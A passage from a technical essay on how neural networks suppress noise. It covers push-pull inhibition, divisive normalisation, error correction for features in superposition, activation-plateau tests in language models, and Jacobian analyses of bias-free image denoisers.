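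*Push-pull inhibition* is a gate that does respond to the input. Nicola Strisciuglio, Manuel Lopez-Antequera and Nicolai Petkov introduced it into convolutional networks in 2019, based on a model of cells in the visual system. A "push" unit applies a kernel k, and a "pull" unit applies a wider version of k with the opposite sign, written −k′. The response to an image x is

ReLU(k∗x) − α ReLU(−k′∗x),

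where ∗ is convolution and α sets the strength of the inhibition. An edge that matches k excites the push unit and keeps the pull unit at zero, so it passes at full height. Noise can excite both, and the pull unit then cancels some of the response.

The gain from one such pair is modest. If α is 1, a further ReLU follows, and the noise in the two units is independent and equally strong, then noise gets through 37.5% of the time instead of 50%, and its power falls from 50% to 34% of s². A fixed threshold of s blocks far more noise, but it also reduces the height of every feature by s. The width of the pull kernel also matters, because if the kernel were an exact copy of k with the opposite sign, the two units would never be active together and there would be nothing to suppress.

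Strisciuglio and colleagues replaced the first convolutional layer with a push-pull layer in two kinds of network, then trained the networks on clean images and tested them on noisy ones. The networks became more robust to random noise and kept their accuracy on clean images. The researchers built the gate in, so the result shows that the gate can help, but not that ordinary training would find it. An ordinary network could represent the gate with two first-layer channels of opposite sign and a unit in the next layer that subtracts one from the other.

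*Divisive normalisation* divides a unit's activity by a measure of the activity around it. David Heeger proposed it in 1992 as a model of cells in the visual cortex. A simple version is

yⱼ = zⱼ / (c + P),

where P is the average strength of a pool of neighbouring units and c is a constant that prevents division by zero. This step alone doesn't filter noise within an image, because it shrinks the signal and the noise in zⱼ by the same factor. It becomes useful when a threshold follows. The unit then responds only if yⱼ exceeds t, which is the same as

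zⱼ > t(c + P).

The effective threshold now rises with the activity of the pool. If the pool contains mostly noise and c is small, doubling the noise roughly doubles the threshold, and the leak rate stays near 0.13% instead of rising to 6.7%. But strong features also raise P, so a weak feature next to a strong one may fall below the threshold.

AlexNet includes a step of this type. It divides each activity by (2 + 0.0001 × Q) to the power 0.75, where Q is the sum of the squared activities at the same position in five neighbouring channels. If all five activities are 10, the Q term adds only 0.05 to the 2, so the step is almost a fixed scaling. If they are all 100, it adds 5, and the division is much stronger. Whether this helps against noise therefore depends on the size of the activities and on the thresholds in the next layer. Batch normalisation, which most later networks use instead,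 has fixed constants after training, so its scaling does not change with the activities.

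## Correction towards learned features

A threshold removes noise from a unit only when the unit's feature is absent. Error correction also works when the feature is present, because it moves a noisy activation back towards one of the values the network has learned to use, whether or not that value is zero.

### Rounding as the simplest case

Suppose a unit should hold a whole number, and noise has turned a 1 into 1.2. Rounding to the nearest integer restores the 1. It removes any disturbance smaller than 0.5 but preserves a real change from 1 to 2 in full. A layer that halves every value is only less sensitive, because it shrinks disturbances and real changes by the same factor. A correcting network suppresses disturbances while still responding to changes that its features produce.

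Two ReLUs can round a feature that should be either 0 or 1:

C(z) = 3 ReLU(z − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(z − 2/3).

The output is 0 when z is below 1/3 and 1 when z is above 2/3. The first ReLU is an ordinary threshold, and the second stops the output from rising past 1. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the function triples any disturbance instead of removing it.

Rounding therefore depends heavily on the strength of the noise. The table gives the result of rounding an integer after adding Gaussian noise.

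| Standard deviation of noise | Wrong integer | Mean squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 0.01 | 0.0000006 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 0.09 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Unlike averaging, rounding almost eliminates weak noise but makes strong noise slightly worse, so it works best when something else has already reduced the noise.

Correction is most useful in deep networks. If each of 20 layers adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an integer, the total noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the network rounds the value to the nearest integer after every layer, the final value is wrong in only about one in 90,000 cases.

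### Interference between overlapping features

A network may need error correction even if its input contains no noise. A layer with d units can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If the layer represents more than d features, which is called *superposition*, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up spurious activity from others, called *interference*.

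The smallest example has two features in one dimension. If neither feature is ever negative, a layer can store both in a single number h, using positive values for the first and negative values for the second. ReLU(h) then returns the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, as long as only one is active. If both are active, they partly or wholly cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this ReLU readout explains nearly all the variance of both features when they are rare enough, while a linear readout can explain at most half.

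In a wide layer with d units, two random directions overlap by about 1/√d. If s features are active with a value of 1, reading an inactive feature gives about √(s/d) instead of 0. With 1,000 units and ten active features, the reading is about 0.1.

The same image always produces the same interference, so interference is not noise in the sense used so far. But it disturbs a readout in much the same way, and a mechanism that removes interference will also remove noise that is no larger. A network could therefore learn error correction from clean images alone and resist noise as a by-product.

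### Why computing with overlapping features needs correction

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) works out how a network could compute with features in superposition. In the main task, the network receives m binary features, only a few of them active at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. A unit that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes one AND, so the obvious design needs one unit per pair.

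Their design uses far fewer units. Each unit adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. The next layer computes the AND of a particular pair by averaging all the units whose subsets contain both features. Other active features wrongly switch on some of these units, but usually only a small share, so averaging keeps the error small.

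Some error remains, and because the next layer has to compute with it, errors can grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues also prove that even when a plane separates the activations with a feature from those without it, the next layer may be unable to compute an AND of two such features if the gap between the groups is too small. The network therefore has to restore the gap between 0 and 1 as it goes.

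Their solution is to put a correcting layer after each computing layer. It works in three steps:

1. Read each feature, which gives its value plus some interference.
2. Write that value to a new random set of units, with a weight of +1 or −1 chosen at random for each unit.
3. Round each unit to the nearest integer from −2 to 2.

In step 2, each unit receives interference from many features with random signs, so most of it cancels. Rounding removes the rest completely if it is smaller than 1/3. Errors can remain when several active features write to the same unit and push its total out of range. Such collisions are rare when few features are active, and the next readout averages over them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with d units per layer can use this method to compute with about d^1.5 features through many layers.

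*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, presents a different construction that also works at any depth. Each layer recovers its features exactly, so no error accumulates. Both designs restore clean values between computations.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also assume binary features and very wide layers. Shi and colleagues call the argument for deep networks a proof sketch, and note that even the bound for one layer contains a factor of about 25 billion when there are a million features.

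### Vaintrob's denoising network

In January 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob, one of Hänni's co-authors, trained a small network on the correcting step alone. The input is a list of d numbers, where two or three are 1 and the rest are 0, with Gaussian noise added to each. The network has to output the clean list, so the ideal function rounds every number to the nearest integer. The case with two ones is called *two-hot*.

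The network has one hidden layer and no biases:

y = D φ(Ex), with φ(z) = tanh(z)³.

E and D are the input and output weight matrices. If the hidden layer has fewer than d units, the network has to use superposition. The function tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1, and cubing makes it flat around zero. For example, φ(0.15) is 0.003, φ(1.5) is 0.74 and φ(3) is 0.99. Each hidden unit therefore performs a smooth version of rounding to −1, 0 or 1.

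Under ordinary squared error, a network that outputs only zeros can score better than one that finds the ones. With d = 3,072 and two ones in the target, the all-zero output has a total squared error of 2. A network that finds both ones perfectly does worse if its typical error on the other 3,070 numbers exceeds 0.026. Vaintrob therefore rebalanced the loss to discourage the all-zero output.

Without superposition, when the hidden layer had more units than there were features, each unit handled at most one feature, and every trained weight took one of five values, apart from small numerical errors. With superposition, in a network with 1,024 hidden units and 3,072 features, the input weights formed a large cluster around 0 and smaller clusters at a magnitude of about 1.5. The weights appeared to fall into these clusters at random, and the values within each cluster varied.

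Vaintrob attributes this variation to crowding. The features cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap irregularly, and each weight adjusts to its own overlaps. The variation did not come from a limited set of examples, because the network trained on practically unlimited data. A network with a more common activation function and loss developed a more complicated arrangement of weights, so these clusters are not a general sign of error correction.

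### Activation plateaus in language models

If a large network corrects errors, a small change to one of its activations should fade in later layers. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found *activation plateaus* in GPT-2 small, an early language model. These are regions around normal activations where small changes hardly alter the model's output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. A network that is insensitive to all small changes would also have plateaus, so a better test has to compare the effects of changes along feature directions with those of changes along other directions.

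Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, carried out such a test, mainly on the language model Gemma-2-9B. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a vector for each one, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. The test disturbs this vector at an early layer:

1. Take the vector a at layer 2 for the last token of a five-token snippet of web text.
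2. Rotate it by an angle α towards a chosen direction while keeping its length the same. The new vector is cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u, where u is the unit vector along the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to a.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the vector moves in the second-to-last one.
4. Repeat this for 30 snippets and take the median at each angle.

The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which the median movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest movement that the less responsive of the two can cause. A smaller angle means the model is more sensitive to that direction.

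### The exponent test

The researchers then compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. They assumed that the response depends on

w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p,

where v₁ and v₂ are the components of the disturbance along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ measure how sensitive the model is to each. The exponent p describes what happens to mixtures. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a disturbance along one of them to break the plateau.

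| Exponent p | Size of an even mixture needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| 3.4 | 1.15 |
| Infinite | 1.41 |

An exponent above 2 means that the model responds more to the pure directions than to their mixtures, as error correction predicts. If the exponent is infinite, each direction has its own threshold, and a mixture has no effect until one of its components crosses the threshold for its direction.

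With p = 2, the model cannot single out a set of features in this way. If w₁ and w₂ are equal, the formula gives the squared length of the disturbance, which doesn't depend on its direction. If they differ, the response to an even mixture is halfway between the responses to the two features, so the model responds more to the mixture than to the weaker feature. With many features, the response depends on vᵀAv, where the matrix A has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as v has dimensions. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, and no such matrix can make the model more sensitive to every feature than to all other directions.

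Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three types of direction that might correspond to features:

- *Contrastive* directions are average differences between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 concepts included gender, wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages.
- *MELBO* directions come from a search for the directions that change later layers most.
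- *Sparse-autoencoder* directions come from a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. Each unit supplies one direction.

There were also three types of control: random directions, principal directions (PCA) of the activations, and averages of 30 differences between random pairs of activations. The last is the strictest because its directions were built in the same way as the contrastive ones, but without matching the prompts.

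| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result is the strongest. When the researchers gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The contrastive exponents also stayed above 2 in five other language models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and when the researchers changed the layers, the measure of response, the threshold or the source of the text. The mean was between 2.24 and 2.63 across these variations.

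The MELBO result is weaker because its interval almost reaches 2, and because searching for directions with large effects may itself favour directions whose mixtures have smaller effects. Even for contrastive directions, the effect is modest, since an exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture has to be only 5% larger to break the plateau.

### Checking the test on known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers also tried the method on a network with known features. They used Vaintrob's design with 1,024 hidden units and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. They drew the input weights at random from −1, 0 and 1 rather than training them by gradient descent, used the same weights for the output, and fitted only two overall scaling factors.

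The exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features. It fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from them, and was between 2.3 and 2.6 at a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The exponent of about 2.3 in language models could therefore mean that the contrastive directions only roughly match the true features. But 2.3 could also be the true value, and the researchers put little weight on the exact numbers from such a simple network.

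This check shows that the test can detect error correction when it is present, but other mechanisms might also give exponents above 2. For example, independent thresholds give a high exponent by keeping weak false features at zero, even if nothing restores a disturbed feature that should be active. In the toy network, the researchers disturbed only inactive features. In the language models, they started from arbitrary snippets of text, where most of the tested concepts were probably absent too. The results are therefore evidence that the networks suppress false features, which is only half of what rounding does. To test the other half, one could weaken or strengthen an active feature and see whether later layers return it to its usual value.

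The paper gives two other possible explanations for plateaus. The model might have learned a broad robustness for some other reason, so that wide regions of activations lead to similar outputs. Or normal activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers might push disturbed activations back to that surface without treating any fixed direction as a feature. Either way, the difference between contrastive directions and controls would still need an explanation.

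An exponent above 2 also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Does training produce computation in superposition?

The argument for correcting layers depends on networks computing with overlapping features, which is hard to establish even in a small trained network. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. A network that computes 50 of these perfectly and ignores the rest has an average loss of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower loss, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had units.

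Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The network had a second path that carried the inputs around the ReLU units, and this path mixed a little of each input into the others. Training the network was therefore equivalent to training the 50 units alone on the target

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the mixing. The units gained their advantage by fitting the linear term Mx. When the researchers set M to zero, the advantage vanished, and a network trained with mixing lost it as soon as training continued without mixing. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism remains unclear.

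A follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), removed the second path and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. One error of 1 then adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of 0.1, compared with 100 under squared error, so ignoring half the inputs is heavily penalized.

The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When the researchers moved the activity caused by one input onto the units that another input activates, the network's largest output switched to the one for that other input in every pair they tested.

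Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it did so in this task depended on the loss. The study did not test cross-entropy, which most classifiers use. Its network also had only one hidden layer, so errors could not build up over several layers, and the paper leaves open whether deeper networks would develop correcting layers. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms can operate in a layer with far fewer units than features, so a small number of units is not enough to identify the mechanism.

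### An argument from Bayesian learning

Another reason to expect error correction comes from a theory of learning that gives each setting of a model's parameters a probability based on how well it predicts the data. If a solution keeps working when its parameters change slightly, nearby settings are also good, so the region around it has more total probability.

The essay *Simple versus Short* applies this idea to Turing machines, which are idealised computers. Suppose the machine has a small probability h of misreading one symbol of its program each time it reads that symbol. If one misreading spoils the answer, the chance of a wrong answer is about h. If the machine instead runs the program three times and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong only if at least two runs fail, which has a probability of about 3h².

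To keep this chance below 1 in 10,000, h must be below 0.0001 without the vote, but only below about 0.006 with it. The version with error correction therefore works over a range of h nearly 60 times as wide, so Bayesian learning favors it, all else being equal.

According to the essay, nobody knows whether neural network training also favours such solutions. The argument also concerns errors in the program, which corresponds to a network's weights rather than its input. Even if training does favour such solutions, they might tolerate damaged weights without removing noise from an image. The later layers of AlexNet tolerated damaged weights in experiments by Cheney and colleagues.

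### Evidence from convolutional networks

The evidence for error correction comes from language models and toy networks. No published study seems to have measured activation plateaus or the exponent p in a convolutional network.

The closest result comes from an older paper on a different question, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017). The paper studied LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images and found 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly around many different images. Noise confined to these directions changed the network's answers much more often than equally strong noise perpendicular to them.

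The network therefore suppressed many disturbances and stayed sensitive to others. Error correction would produce this result, but so would a response with p = 2 if 200 eigenvalues of A were large and the rest small. The experiment did not compare single directions with their mixtures, so it cannot distinguish error correction from a linear filter that passes some directions and suppresses the others.

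## Networks trained to output the clean image

Denoising autoencoders are one kind of *denoiser*, a network that outputs an estimate of the clean image. A denoiser's filter is easier to inspect than a classifier's because the output is an image, and we can trace each output pixel back to the input pixels that contributed to it.

### Why the best output is an average

Training takes a clean image x, adds noise n to get y = x + n, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mean of ‖x − f(y)‖², where f(y) is the network's output. Many different clean images could have led to the same y. For a given y, the mean squared error is

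(total variance of x given y) + ‖f(y) − Mean[x | y]‖².

The network cannot change the first term. The second term is zero when the network outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y.

For example, suppose a pixel is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise is Gaussian. The best output is then

1 / (1 + e^((1 − 2y)/(2σ²))).

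For a noisy value of 0.8, this gives 0.999 if σ is 0.2, 0.77 if σ is 0.5 and 0.57 if σ is 1. With weak noise, the best denoiser almost rounds to the nearest permitted value, as in error correction. With strong noise, its output stays closer to the overall mean of 0.5, which avoids the large errors that rounding would make. Similarly, denoised photographs look blurred where the noise has hidden the detail, because the output there is an average of several sharp possibilities.

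### Reading the filter of a network without biases

Once we know which ReLUs are on for a given input image, only multiplication and addition remain, so the output is

f(y) = A_y y + b_y.

Here A_y is the Jacobian at y, and b_y is the *net bias*, the combined contribution of all the constants in the network. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues trained denoisers without these constants, including those in batch normalisation. The net bias is then zero, so the output is exactly the Jacobian times the input. Row i of A_y gives the weight of each input pixel in output pixel i.

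A network with a single ReLU shows how gating and averaging combine. Take three neighbouring pixels a, b and c, and estimate the middle one as

½(b + c) + ReLU(½(a − c)).

If a is larger than c, the ReLU is on and the expression equals ½(a + b). Otherwise it equals ½(b + c). The table shows the results for noisy versions of two edges, with clean values of (8, 8, 2) and (2, 8, 8).

| Noisy pixels | ReLU | Weights on a, b, c | Output |
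|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 3 | On | ½, ½, 0 | 8 |
| 1, 9, 7 | Off | 0, ½, ½ | 8 |

The gate selects the two pixels on the bright side of the edge, and the network averages them. A fixed average of all three pixels would give about 6. This small network has flaws that a larger one could avoid. It blurs a pixel on the dark side of an edge, and in a flat region, which neighbour it uses depends on the noise, so the output there is too bright by 0.28σ on average.

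Mohan and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in four convolutional architectures trained on photographs. In the rows they plotted, the weights added up to one, so each output pixel was a local weighted average, although some weights were negative. The weights spread over a wide area in uniform regions and stayed mostly on one side of any nearby edge. With stronger noise they spread further, as in a Wiener filter, but still followed the boundaries in the image.

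They also analysed the whole matrix A_y with a *singular value decomposition*, which writes it as a sum of simple operations. Each operation measures the input along one direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a number sᵢ (the singular value) and outputs it along a direction uᵢ. On ten photographs with noise of standard deviation 50, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, most singular values were close to zero. For the others, uᵢ and vᵢ were nearly the same direction, which makes the matrix nearly symmetric. The network therefore approximates a projection that keeps the part of the image in a small subspace and removes the rest.

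The sum of the squared singular values gives the effective dimension D of this subspace. If the switching pattern stays fixed, the total noise power falls from Nσ² in an image of N pixels to Dσ². The patches in this analysis had 1,600 pixels, so a subspace with D = 100, for instance, would let through a sixteenth of the noise power. Three measurements describe how the subspace changes:

- It contained almost all of the clean image at noise levels from 10 to 100.
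- Its dimension fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ as the noise increased.
- The subspace for weak noise contained more than 95% of the subspace for stronger noise.

The network thus discards the least reliable detail first. If D is proportional to 1/σ, the remaining noise power Dσ² is proportional to σ, so doubling σ doubles the error, whereas it would quadruple the error if the subspace were fixed.

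### Noise levels outside the training range

Removing the biases also helped the networks denoise images at noise levels outside their training range. Mohan and colleagues trained a standard denoiser, DnCNN, with and without biases on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10. Within that range, the two versions performed about equally well. At 90, the version with biases performed poorly, while the version without them performed about as well as the best methods available. In the networks with biases, the net bias was small within the training range but grew sharply beyond it.

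Part of the explanation is that a ReLU network without biases treats an image the same way at any scale. For any positive number α,

f(αy) = αf(y).

Dividing every pixel by nine turns an image with noise of 90 into a fainter one with noise of 10, which is within the training range. The network therefore only has to handle the lower contrast, and photographs already contain many low-contrast regions. The gates' thresholds also scale with the input. In the three-pixel network, the ReLU compares a with c, so multiplying all the pixels by nine doesn't change whether it is on. A fixed threshold would let through more noise as the noise grew.

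This argument is incomplete, because low-contrast photographs may differ from typical training images in other ways, and Mohan and colleagues say their observations do not fully explain the result. Their networks trained on Gaussian noise also worked on uniformly distributed noise. But when they trained networks to remove blur as well as noise, leaving out the biases did not help them handle new levels of blur.

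Later work uses both the design and the way of reading it. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the scaling argument to a compact denoiser built from a newer type of convolutional block. *JaRS* (2026) uses the Jacobian's row sums to find memorised content in *diffusion models*, which generate images by denoising random noise step by step. It finds that, at intermediate noise levels, the denoisers preserve the local mean, as weights that sum to one would, except where the model has memorised training images. In a memorised region, the output depends less on the input, so the weights need not sum to one.

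### Shrinkage in directions that depend on the image

Theory also predicts a nearly symmetric Jacobian. For Gaussian noise, the Jacobian of the best possible denoiser is

J = Cov[x | y] / σ²,

where Cov[x | y] is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced y. A covariance matrix is always symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If all the plausible clean images agree along some direction, the eigenvalue for it is zero, and the denoiser ignores small changes to its input in that direction. For clean images that follow a bell curve with variance λ along a direction, the formula gives λ/(λ + σ²), the Wiener factor. For photographs, the covariance depends on y, so the best filter differs from image to image.

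Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, used this result to study what networks learn. They treated the Jacobian of a denoiser without biases as symmetric, which is approximately true, and wrote its output as

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ cₖ eₖ.

The eₖ are the Jacobian's eigenvectors, cₖ is the component of the noisy image along eₖ, and λₖ is the eigenvalue that multiplies cₖ. The network in effect splits the image into components, shrinks each one and adds them back together. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues both depend on the noisy image.

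If we knew the clean image and its component xₖ along each direction, the best factor would be

xₖ² / (xₖ² + σ²).

This factor has the same form as the Wiener factor, but uses the component's power in this one image instead of its average over many images. It therefore keeps most of a component well above the noise level and removes most of one well below it, with a smooth transition between. The total error is roughly σ² for each component above the noise level, plus the total power of the components below it. This error is smallest when the directions concentrate the image in a few large components.

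In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the eigenvectors looked like waves that followed the contours and smooth regions of the input face. The waves became finer as their eigenvalues decreased. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a *geometry-adaptive harmonic basis*. As in low-pass filtering, the network shrinks fine waves most, but because the waves run along contours, it can smooth along an edge without blurring across it.

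The filter did not depend on particular training images. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces learned nearly the same function, whereas networks trained on 100 faces or fewer memorised them. To find out whether the architecture itself favours these waves, the researchers trained networks on three artificial kinds of image:

- *Smooth regions with smooth boundaries.* Waves that follow the contours are known to be nearly optimal here, and the error fell with the noise at close to the best possible rate.
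- *Disks.* Each image contained one disk, and five numbers described its position, size and brightness and the brightness of the background. For weak noise, the best filter keeps only the five directions in which these numbers change the image. The network kept those five but also several unnecessary waves, which let extra noise through.
- *Scrambled faces.* The researchers applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every face. No information was lost, but neighbouring pixels no longer belonged together, and the network performed much worse than on normal faces.

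The disks are the strongest evidence, because the network developed waves even though they made its output worse. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that convolution produces the waves and that ReLUs adapt them to the image. But they do not test these two causes separately or define the basis exactly.

### Later evidence on the adaptive basis

Other architectures can denoise well without these waves. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar waves in a standard U-Net, a convolutional network that processes images at several resolutions. It also reports that the eigenvectors of a *transformer*, a network in which each position takes a weighted average over other positions using weights computed from the image, were sparse, irregular patterns. Yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the transformer had a smaller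 gap than the U-Net between its performance on training images and on new ones.

The transformer did learn to average locally. With more training images, each position depended more on its neighbours, and the gap shrank further when An and colleagues restricted the first six of its 12 layers to small windows. Both designs may therefore learn image-dependent local averaging, while the waves are specific to convolutional networks.

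Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, give further evidence that architecture shapes what a denoiser learns. They trained a separate diffusion model on each of several sets of small images, and the images in each set varied along only one direction. A convolutional U-Net learned some directions much better than others and did worst on low-frequency patterns. They traced part of an asymmetry in the untrained network to the way it enlarges its channels. The experiment measured the quality of generated images rather than denoising error, so it doesn't contradict the finding that denoisers preserve low-frequency patterns best.

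Denoisers with similar accuracy can also have different filters. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compared three transformer-based denoisers with almost indistinguishable denoising errors and found that the ones that generated better images had Jacobians with larger leading eigenvalues. Training such networks to respond more strongly along directions important to the data improved the generated images, as did training them to suppress irrelevant directions, and doing both improved the images more. The Jacobians were not perfectly symmetric, so a trained denoiser only approximates the ideal one.

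### A learned transform followed by thresholds

Denoisers without biases show that a network can filter noise without fixed thresholds. They do not show what ordinary denoisers use their biases for. Zavala-Mondragón, de With and van der Sommen (2023), in *A signal processing interpretation of noise-reduction convolutional neural networks*, compare these networks to older methods that split an image into components, threshold them and put the image back together. In its simplest form, the network computes

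K′ ReLU(Ky + b).

The kernels K split the image into channels, the biases b and the ReLU apply thresholds, and the kernels K′ recombine the channels. As in the soft threshold, K needs pairs of kernels with opposite signs to preserve the whole image. With such pairs and suitable kernels K′, setting b to zero makes the network return the noisy image unchanged.

Two pixels, p and q, are enough to show the principle. Their mean is m = ½(p + q), and half their difference is h = ½(p − q), so p = m + h and q = m − h. The table shows the result of applying a soft threshold of 0.5 to h.

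| Noisy pixels | h | h after threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2, 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 5, 5 |
| 8, 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5, 2.5 |

When the two pixels differ by a small amount, the network averages them. When they differ by a large amount, the first output is p − 0.5, so its row in the Jacobian is (1, 0) and the net bias is −0.5. The threshold switches the network between averaging and preserving an edge, as the ReLU did in the three-pixel network. If the threshold is set to zero, the network returns the original pixels in both cases.

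The best threshold depends on how much signal a channel contains. Suppose its clean values follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and more large values than a bell curve, with scale s. The most probable clean value is then the noisy value after a soft threshold of

t = σ²/s.

With σ = 0.1, a channel with s = 0.2 gets a threshold of 0.05. A channel with s = 0.01 gets a threshold of 1, or ten standard deviations of the noise, which silences it almost completely. But training with squared error pushes a network to output the average clean value rather than the most probable one, so even an ideal network would only approximate this rule.

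### Setting the biases to zero

To see whether training produces such thresholds, Zavala-Mondragón and colleagues trained a small network with three encoding and three decoding layers. The training images showed random overlapping triangles with noise of standard deviation 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They tested the network on a photograph of a cameraman. When they set all its biases to zero and tested it again, part of the noise texture came back.

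This is what the threshold account predicts. The researchers suggest that linear filtering removed the rest of the noise, because K and K′ would still average without the biases. But the evidence comes from one test photograph, and setting every bias to zero also changes which units are on throughout the network. Comparing this result with the effect of random bias changes of the same size would show whether the noise returns specifically because the thresholds are gone.

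K and K′ need certain properties to be able to reconstruct any image. In the deepest layer, they came close to having these properties only when both started training with identical weights. With different starting weights they did not, but the denoised photographs looked almost the same. A network can therefore denoise well without the exact transform that the theory describes.

Another test compared the original network with two variants, one trained without biases and one that multiplied its biases by an estimate of the noise level in each image. All three trained at a noise level of 0.1, and the original network deteriorated most as the noise rose to 0.225. Because both variants did better, success at new noise levels does not show whether a network uses thresholds that grow with the noise or gates without biases.

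These results also show why it matters when an experiment removes the biases. Removing them after training tests whether that network relies on them, while removing them before training tests whether other weights can do the same job, which they could here. A network can therefore depend on its thresholds even if the task does not require them.

Zavala-Mondragón and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because the trained networks' behavior depended strongly on the learning rate and the starting weights. They also warn against taking the transform-and-threshold formula as a literal description of trained networks. The sensitivity to the learning rate is plausible, since Ahn and colleagues found that their networks developed clearly negative biases only at large learning rates.

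### How much carries over to classifiers

All these findings come from networks that output images, and a classifier has a different goal. With cross-entropy, its best output for a class C is

P(C | y) = Mean[P(C | x) | y],

the average probability of the class over all the clean images that could have produced y. It doesn't need to reconstruct any of them. Suppose a noisy image shows a thin vertical line, but the noise makes its exact position uncertain. The best denoiser outputs a blurred line, while a classifier that distinguishes vertical from horizontal lines can still be certain of its answer. A classifier can also discard the fine texture that a denoiser has to preserve, along with any noise in it.

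The Jacobian can still be read this way for an ordinary ReLU classifier, which also computes A_y y + b_y for each image. But each row of A_y gives the weight of each pixel in a class score, so a row's weights need not sum to one or form a local average. The matrix is also not square, so it cannot be symmetric. A small subspace is no longer evidence of a learned filter. With 16 classes, A_y has only 16 rows, so for a fixed switching pattern the scores can respond to at most 16 directions, whether or not the network trained on noise.

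Units in the hidden layers are more informative. A unit's effective kernel for a given image is the set of derivatives of its output with respect to the pixels, which includes the effects of all earlier layers. If this kernel spreads along edges and widens as the noise increases, the classifier averages adaptively, as the denoisers do. But the kernel describes only one pattern of open and closed gates, and noise can change that pattern. An experiment must hold the gates fixed to separate their effect from that of the averaging.

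Studying the hidden layers of a denoiser can give the wrong idea of how a classifier's hidden layers work. Many denoisers, including DnCNN, estimate the noise and subtract it from the input. According to Zavala-Mondragón and colleagues, the ReLUs in such a network should suppress the image and let the noise through. A standard classifier doesn't end with this subtraction, so if its hidden layers suppressed the image, they would remove the information needed to classify it.

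## Where in a classifier the noise is removed

A classifier outputs only class scores, so we have to look for its filter in the hidden layers. We can start by finding the layers where the noise shrinks relative to the signal.

### Following noise through the layers

To find them, Jang and colleagues measured how much noise each layer tolerates. For one layer, the steps are:

1. Show the network a clean image and record the activity of every unit in the layer.
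2. Blend the same image with noise, giving the object weight w and the noise weight 1 − w, and record the same units.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of activities.
4. Repeat this for values of w from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the object), and find the w at which the correlation reaches 0.5.

Call this w the layer's *half-correlation point*. The lower it is, the more noise the layer tolerates.

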